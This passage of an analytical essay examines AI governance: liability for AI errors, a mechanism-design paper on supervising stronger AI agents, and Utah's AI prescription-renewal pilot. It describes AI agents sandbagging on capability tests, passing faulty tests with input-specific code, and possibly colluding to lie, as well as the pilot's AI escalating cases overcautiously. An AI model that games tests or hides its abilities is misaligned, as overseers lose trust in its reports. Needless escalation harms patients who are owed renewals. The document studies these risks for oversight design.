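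### Who can carry the penalty for an AI system

An AI system has no license, savings or career to lose. Developers can discourage bad behavior during training, but a law firm that uses the finished system usually can't. Telling the system about a penalty may deter it somewhat. In Vaid's experiment, fewer agents copied the cheat after reading a note that its author had been penalized, but about two-thirds still did. The note also said that the acceptance had been reversed, so the penalty may not have caused the drop. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) lists reputation, credit-like scores and audits triggered by unusual behavior as possible incentives for AI agents, but leaves them as questions for research.

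For now, only people or companies can be penalized, and a penalty helps most when it falls on whoever could have prevented the error. Suppose a developer sells a model to accounting firms, which use it to prepare tax returns for shopkeepers. The model sometimes includes a deduction that does not exist. A shopkeeper can check whether the receipts are genuine but probably doesn't know the tax rules. An accounting firm can decide which returns an accountant reads before filing, but only the developer can retrain the model.

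If the false deduction costs each of 1,000 firms $5,000, they lose $5 million in total. The developer could fix the fault for $1 million, but no single firm would pay that much to avoid a $5,000 loss. If the firms bear the whole loss, the developer has a reason to fix the fault only if customers complain or leave. Making the developer bear all of it would give the firms less reason to read the returns.

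A sensible division of liability would make the developer pay for faults that recur across customers, the accounting firm for its choices about permissions and review, and the shopkeeper for false information. Bressman and colleagues' licensing proposal instead divides liability by risk and autonomy. Either arrangement needs records that show what went wrong and a company that can pay, since a start-up with $2 million in the bank has little more to fear from a $100 million claim than from a $2 million one.

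Penalties on companies can improve the system before release and the review after it, but they do not act as an incentive on the system itself when it works on a particular return. Before a firm uses the developer's liability to justify checking fewer returns, it should find out whether that liability has made the model more accurate.

### Eliciting honest work from a more capable agent

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) examines what a supervisor can achieve with rewards and permissions alone. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with writing rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't, such as bidders in an auction. Here the supervisor doesn't know what the AI agent wants or what it can do, so the agent may sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities.

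One of their models can be restated as a spending limit for an agent who pays bills. The right payment is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and the agent knows the right amount but prefers to overspend by a fixed sum. If that sum is $300, the best limit is $700. This limit affects the agent whenever the right payment is above $400, and right payments in that range average $700. If the agent prefers to overspend by only $100, the best limit is $900.

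Now suppose the supervisor has one of two agents, one able to make payments only up to $800 and the other able to make payments of any size. A test can reveal which one it is, but the stronger agent can fail the test on purpose.

| | Weaker agent's ideal limit | Stronger agent's ideal limit | Does the test help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent overspends by $300, stronger by $100 | $700 | $900 | Yes, because the stronger agent gains by showing its ability |
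| Weaker agent overspends by $100, stronger by $300 | $800 | $700 | No, because the stronger agent gains by hiding it |

In the second case, the supervisor's best option is to set one limit for both agents, about $776 if the two are equally likely. Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that a policy based on test results works only if an agent that shows more ability never gets less freedom. Many AI safety policies do the opposite, by adding restrictions when a model shows dangerous abilities. The restrictions may still be right, but they allow a model to keep more freedom by underperforming.

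The paper also considers a weak monitor that can see how biased a stronger agent is but is also biased itself. Suppose the strong agent wants to overspend by $300 and the monitor wants it to overspend by $100. If the monitor may set any reward, it will cancel only $200 of the bias, and the supervisor will overpay by $100 every time.

The proposed solution is a fixed menu of rewards that punishes this kind of understatement. If the monitor reports a bias of $200 when the true figure is $300, the strong agent will gain by making an absurd payment, say $1,800, whenever the right amount is above $900. The monitor dislikes that more than it likes the extra $100, so it reports the true figure, and the agent pays exactly the right amount. The supervisor doesn't need to know the monitor's bias, only an upper limit on it. But the supervisor must really allow the $1,800 payments, and a monitor that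 honestly underestimated the bias by $100 would trigger one on about a tenth of the bills.

Several agents can also help keep one another honest. In another example, each of two agents has private information that affects what it expects the other to report. The supervisor rewards each agent according to how well its report predicts the other's. Honest reporting earns a higher average score than lying, and the supervisor can multiply the rewards until the difference outweighs any reason to lie. This works only if rewards cost the supervisor nothing and have no upper limit, and if agents with different information have different expectations about each other's reports. The proof shows that honesty is a stable outcome, but it does not rule out other stable outcomes, such as an agreement to lie.

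All these results assume that agents pursue consistent goals and respond to rewards, and that the supervisor commits to the rules in advance. If a supervisor promises more freedom for a high score but tightens the limits when an agent earns one, the next agent has a reason to hide its ability. The models cover a single round of decisions, whereas real agents work through long tasks and supervisors change the rules as they learn.

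The assumption that agents can hide ability but not fake it is probably the hardest to satisfy. The agents in Vaid's study faked ability whenever they passed the faulty test with code written for that one input. A supervisor who grants permissions based on test scores therefore needs tests that an agent cannot pass by cheating.

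## Graded review already applied to AI services

Utah is already expanding what one AI system may do according to how it performs. Since January 2026, patients there with long-term conditions who run out of refills have been able to ask an AI from a company called Doctronic, instead of a doctor, to renew their prescriptions. Doctors check every renewal at first. If the results are good, they will check renewals after the pharmacy has received them, and later only a sample.

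Authorizing prescriptions without a license is normally illegal. Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce that law against Doctronic for 12 months, as long as the company followed its safety plan. The promise is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

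### How the AI renews a prescription

A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with the patient's record on Surescripts, a network that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health, then decides whether clinical guidelines support a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

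The agreement lists 192 drugs that the AI may renew. The list excludes controlled substances and, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. The laboratory-test exclusion is not strict, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin and the same memo mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin renewals.

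A case can reach a doctor in three ways. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, the pharmacist can refer a renewal that looks wrong, and the system must escalate when a case is complex, the information conflicts or the patient may have a complication.

The signed plan has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
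| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a separate quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The move from phase 1 to phase 2 is like the point in medical training when the supervisor leaves the room. A doctor who finds a mistake in phase 2 can still call the patient, but the patient may have been taking the wrong drug for several days.

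### Conflicting accounts of the phases

When the pilot began, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported, citing Politico, that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the two differ because the office changed the rule. Each group of medications now moves to phase 2 separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

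If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will have reviewed at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance by the time the last group leaves phase 1. A rarely prescribed group, such as eye drugs, could stay in phase 1 long after blood pressure drugs have left it. This is sensible because success with blood pressure drugs is weak evidence about glaucoma drops.

Accounts of phase 2 also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases. But the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes a clinician's review soon after each prescription and leaves random sampling to phase 3, as the agreement does. The difference affects which error rates the review can rule out. If doctors review all of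 the next 1,000 renewals and find no errors, they can rule out an error rate above about 0.3%. If they review 100 of them and find no errors, they can rule out only rates above about 3%.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of cases. The AI escalated the other 28% of requests, and doctors judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

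For every 1,000 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Escalated | More information was needed | 193 |
| Escalated | The AI was overly cautious | 87 |

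The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first doctor disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved, and had objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have approved about 622 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 86%.

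Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small without giving its size, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If the 97% came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate at which neither doctor would agree could plausibly be as high as 7.6%, compared with about 4% if it came from 1,000.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Unnecessary escalations can harm patients, since someone who can't easily renew a prescription may stop taking the drug. But tuning could also remove escalations that patients need. If it eliminated 60 of the 87 unnecessary escalations along with 20 of the 193 necessary ones, another 20 patients in every 1,000 would get a renewal that a doctor would have questioned, nearly doubling the 22 in the table. The state seems to understand this risk. In results quoted in Marginal Revolution's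 *Doc in a Box* (2026), it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

The pilot was still in phase 1 in July 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Its first term ran until October 2026, and the state has to approve any extension.

In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the possible harm in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. A doctor had approved every renewal before the patient received the drug, so the lack of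 serious incidents is little evidence of what the AI would do alone.

### Why agreement can hide mistakes

The doctors used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. Suppose a hospital told a patient last month to stop taking a blood pressure drug, but the old prescription still looks active on Surescripts. The patient forgets to mention the hospital visit, the AI recommends renewal and the reviewing doctor agrees. The pilot records an agreement, even though the patient goes back on a drug they should not be taking.

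Utah's AI office recognized part of this problem in its May memo. A full medical record can include discharge summaries, allergic reactions and recent laboratory results that Surescripts lacks. The office considered requiring either access to that record or a free video appointment, but worried that this would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two, and that Doctronic record the reasons when patients refuse.

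That compromise would keep the service open to people who need it, but it prevents the pilot from measuring some of the most important errors. The state could obtain the full records of a random sample of consenting patients and have doctors judge their renewals again. Patients who consent may differ from those who don't, but the results would still be more informative than another thousand agreements based on incomplete information.

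The reviewing doctors also work for Doctronic, which benefits if they agree with its AI. Even honest doctors may give the system the benefit of the doubt, especially if they see its recommendation before deciding for themselves. Their liability gives them some reason to be careful, but outside doctors who decided without seeing the AI's answer would provide much better evidence.

Utah has started an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, lists outside validation of the reported data among the changes to the pilot. Checking that Doctronic copied its doctors' decisions correctly would be useful, but the evaluators would also have to reassess some of the cases to find out whether those decisions were right.

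According to the same slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison helps because 91% agreement would look much worse if two doctors normally agreed 99% of the time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now asks companies to publish such comparisons. But equal rates of disagreement can involve very different mistakes. Two doctors might disagree about whether a healthy patient needs a recent blood pressure reading, while a doctor and the AI disagree about a dangerous combination of drugs. The American College of Physicians similarly warned the board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

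### What a perfect record would support

Suppose the doctors had found no errors at all. By the usual calculation for a clean sample, 250 correct renewals would rule out an error rate above about 1.2% at 95% confidence, and 1,250 would rule out a rate above about 0.24%. The limits are higher if the doctors miss some errors:

| Renewals with no errors found | Doctors notice every error | They notice 70% | They notice 30% |
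|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.80% |

The original plan would have provided slightly less evidence than the first row suggests, because it counted patients and the AI recommends renewal for only about 72% of requests. If each of the first 250 patients had asked for one drug, doctors would have seen about 180 recommended renewals, enough to rule out only rates above 1.7%. The revised rule avoids this problem by counting filled prescriptions.

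The second row also requires the system to stay the same through both phases. But under the agreement, Doctronic plans to keep improving the AI and its safety settings based on the pilot's results, and none of these changes automatically restarts the count or returns the AI to phase 1.

Phase 3 samples a percentage of renewals, so the amount of evidence depends on how many the service handles. With 2,000 renewals a month, a 10% sample with no errors rules out error rates above about 1.5%, but with 200 a month it rules out only rates above 14%. Either sample could easily miss a rare fault, so the agreement's required automatic checks for dangerous drug combinations will still matter.

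### Risky drugs inside a safe average

A good overall record can hide poor performance on a few dangerous drugs. Suppose only five of the first 250 renewals are for blood thinners and the AI gets 20% of blood thinner cases wrong. It has a 33% chance of getting all five right. If it also gets the other 245 right, it has a perfect record and may start renewing blood thinners without advance review.

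The revised rule largely solves this for blood thinners, which have their own class in the agreement's drug list, but not for every drug. The list puts more than 40 drugs in the cardiovascular class, where common cholesterol and blood pressure tablets would probably account for most renewals. That class originally included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, so doctors could have checked 250 cardiovascular renewals without seeing one for flecainide.

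After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the AI office proposed treating them differently:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the list |
| Blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Ask about bleeding, recent drug changes and planned procedures before each renewal, and require a doctor's visit at about 90 days |
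| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Require a doctor's visit at 60 days and every quarter after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

For the three blood thinners, any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor, however confident the AI was. The state has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital.

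These rules are better than waiting for a problem to show up in the average. They base the amount of review on what could go wrong with each drug, and they bring in information, such as a blood test result, that the AI cannot get by questioning the patient. But the state added them only after the service had opened to patients, even though clinicians had already reviewed the drug list and removed several other drugs. It makes sense for the specialists who treat patients with these drugs to review the list before launch.

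### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot after it had started. In a letter of April 20, 2026, which 11 of its 14 members signed, it recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Its main argument was that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, in which a doctor should ask whether the drug still works and whether the dose is still right. Without that assessment, the board warned, a patient might keep renewing an outdated treatment for years.

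The state refused the next day. Officials said that doctors were reviewing every renewal in phase 1, so the program already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the board to examine the pilot's data and future proposals. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

The reply is convincing about phase 1 but does not answer the board's concern about later phases. Once doctors review renewals only afterwards, the state can no longer rely on advance review to show that the program is safe. It will need evidence about the AI itself, and the results so far provide only a little.

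The board compares the AI with a careful doctor, but real prescription renewals may get much less attention. According to the AI office's memo, covering doctors often work through queues of refill requests with limited review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and a missing medical record matters most in long-term illness.

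To compare the AI fairly with ordinary clinics, the state could take a few hundred renewals from each, remove anything that identifies who made the decision, and ask independent doctors with access to the full records to look for mistakes. If the clinics made more mistakes than the AI, the board's objection would be much weaker. The state should also count delays and refusals, because a system can avoid bad renewals by delaying or refusing appropriate ones.

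### Pass marks in Utah's other pilots

Doctronic's agreement lists the measures the state will consider, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy successfully. It doesn't set a required score for any of them. The state can refuse to approve the next phase, but outsiders can't tell in advance what result would lead it to refuse.

Utah's later agreement with Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, is more specific. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second.

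Passing these tests would still leave some uncertainty about the true disagreement rate. With four disagreements in 250, it could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, and with nine in 1,000, as high as 1.6%. A system with a true rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test by luck.

A third standard applies to pilots in which an AI system starts treatment, such as Nolla Health's service for mild acne. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to weekly retrospective review only after at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, with no failures to stop when the rules required it.

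Doctronic's results show why the state also has to define agreement before it sets a pass mark. If only the first doctor's opinion counts, Doctronic's agreement rate is 91%, which would miss both Legion's 98% threshold and the 95% threshold for the treatment pilots. If either doctor's approval is enough, the rate is 97%, which would pass the treatment pilots' threshold but still miss Legion's.

A pass mark can also create problems. A company could reach 98% by escalating every case that looks slightly difficult, which would be safe but not very useful. More seriously, a reviewing doctor who works for the company might hesitate to record the fifth disagreement, knowing that it would keep the AI in phase 1. Independent reviewers become more important once a pass mark determines what the company may do.

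The rules for the treatment pilots also require an automatic pause, which Doctronic's signed agreement lacks. A severe injury to a patient, a critical system failure or a data breach suspends the AI's independent work and returns every case to human review. With such a rule, officials don't have to decide under pressure whether one bad case is enough to withdraw trust.

### Who answers for a renewal

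Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, and Utah's AI office tells the public that the licensing standards for those doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a doctor who relies on the AI only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient could still sue, but the doctor would be protected from one of the penalties that normally encourage careful supervision.

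The company's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for prescription renewals. The state now bars companies in these pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them either to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

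That gives Doctronic a financial reason to prevent harmful renewals, and only the company can change the AI. The named doctor will be in a more awkward position in phase 3, because if doctors review 5% of renewals, at least 95% will go out under the name of someone who never looked at them. That doctor should at least be able to stop the service when reviewers find a serious mistake in the sample.
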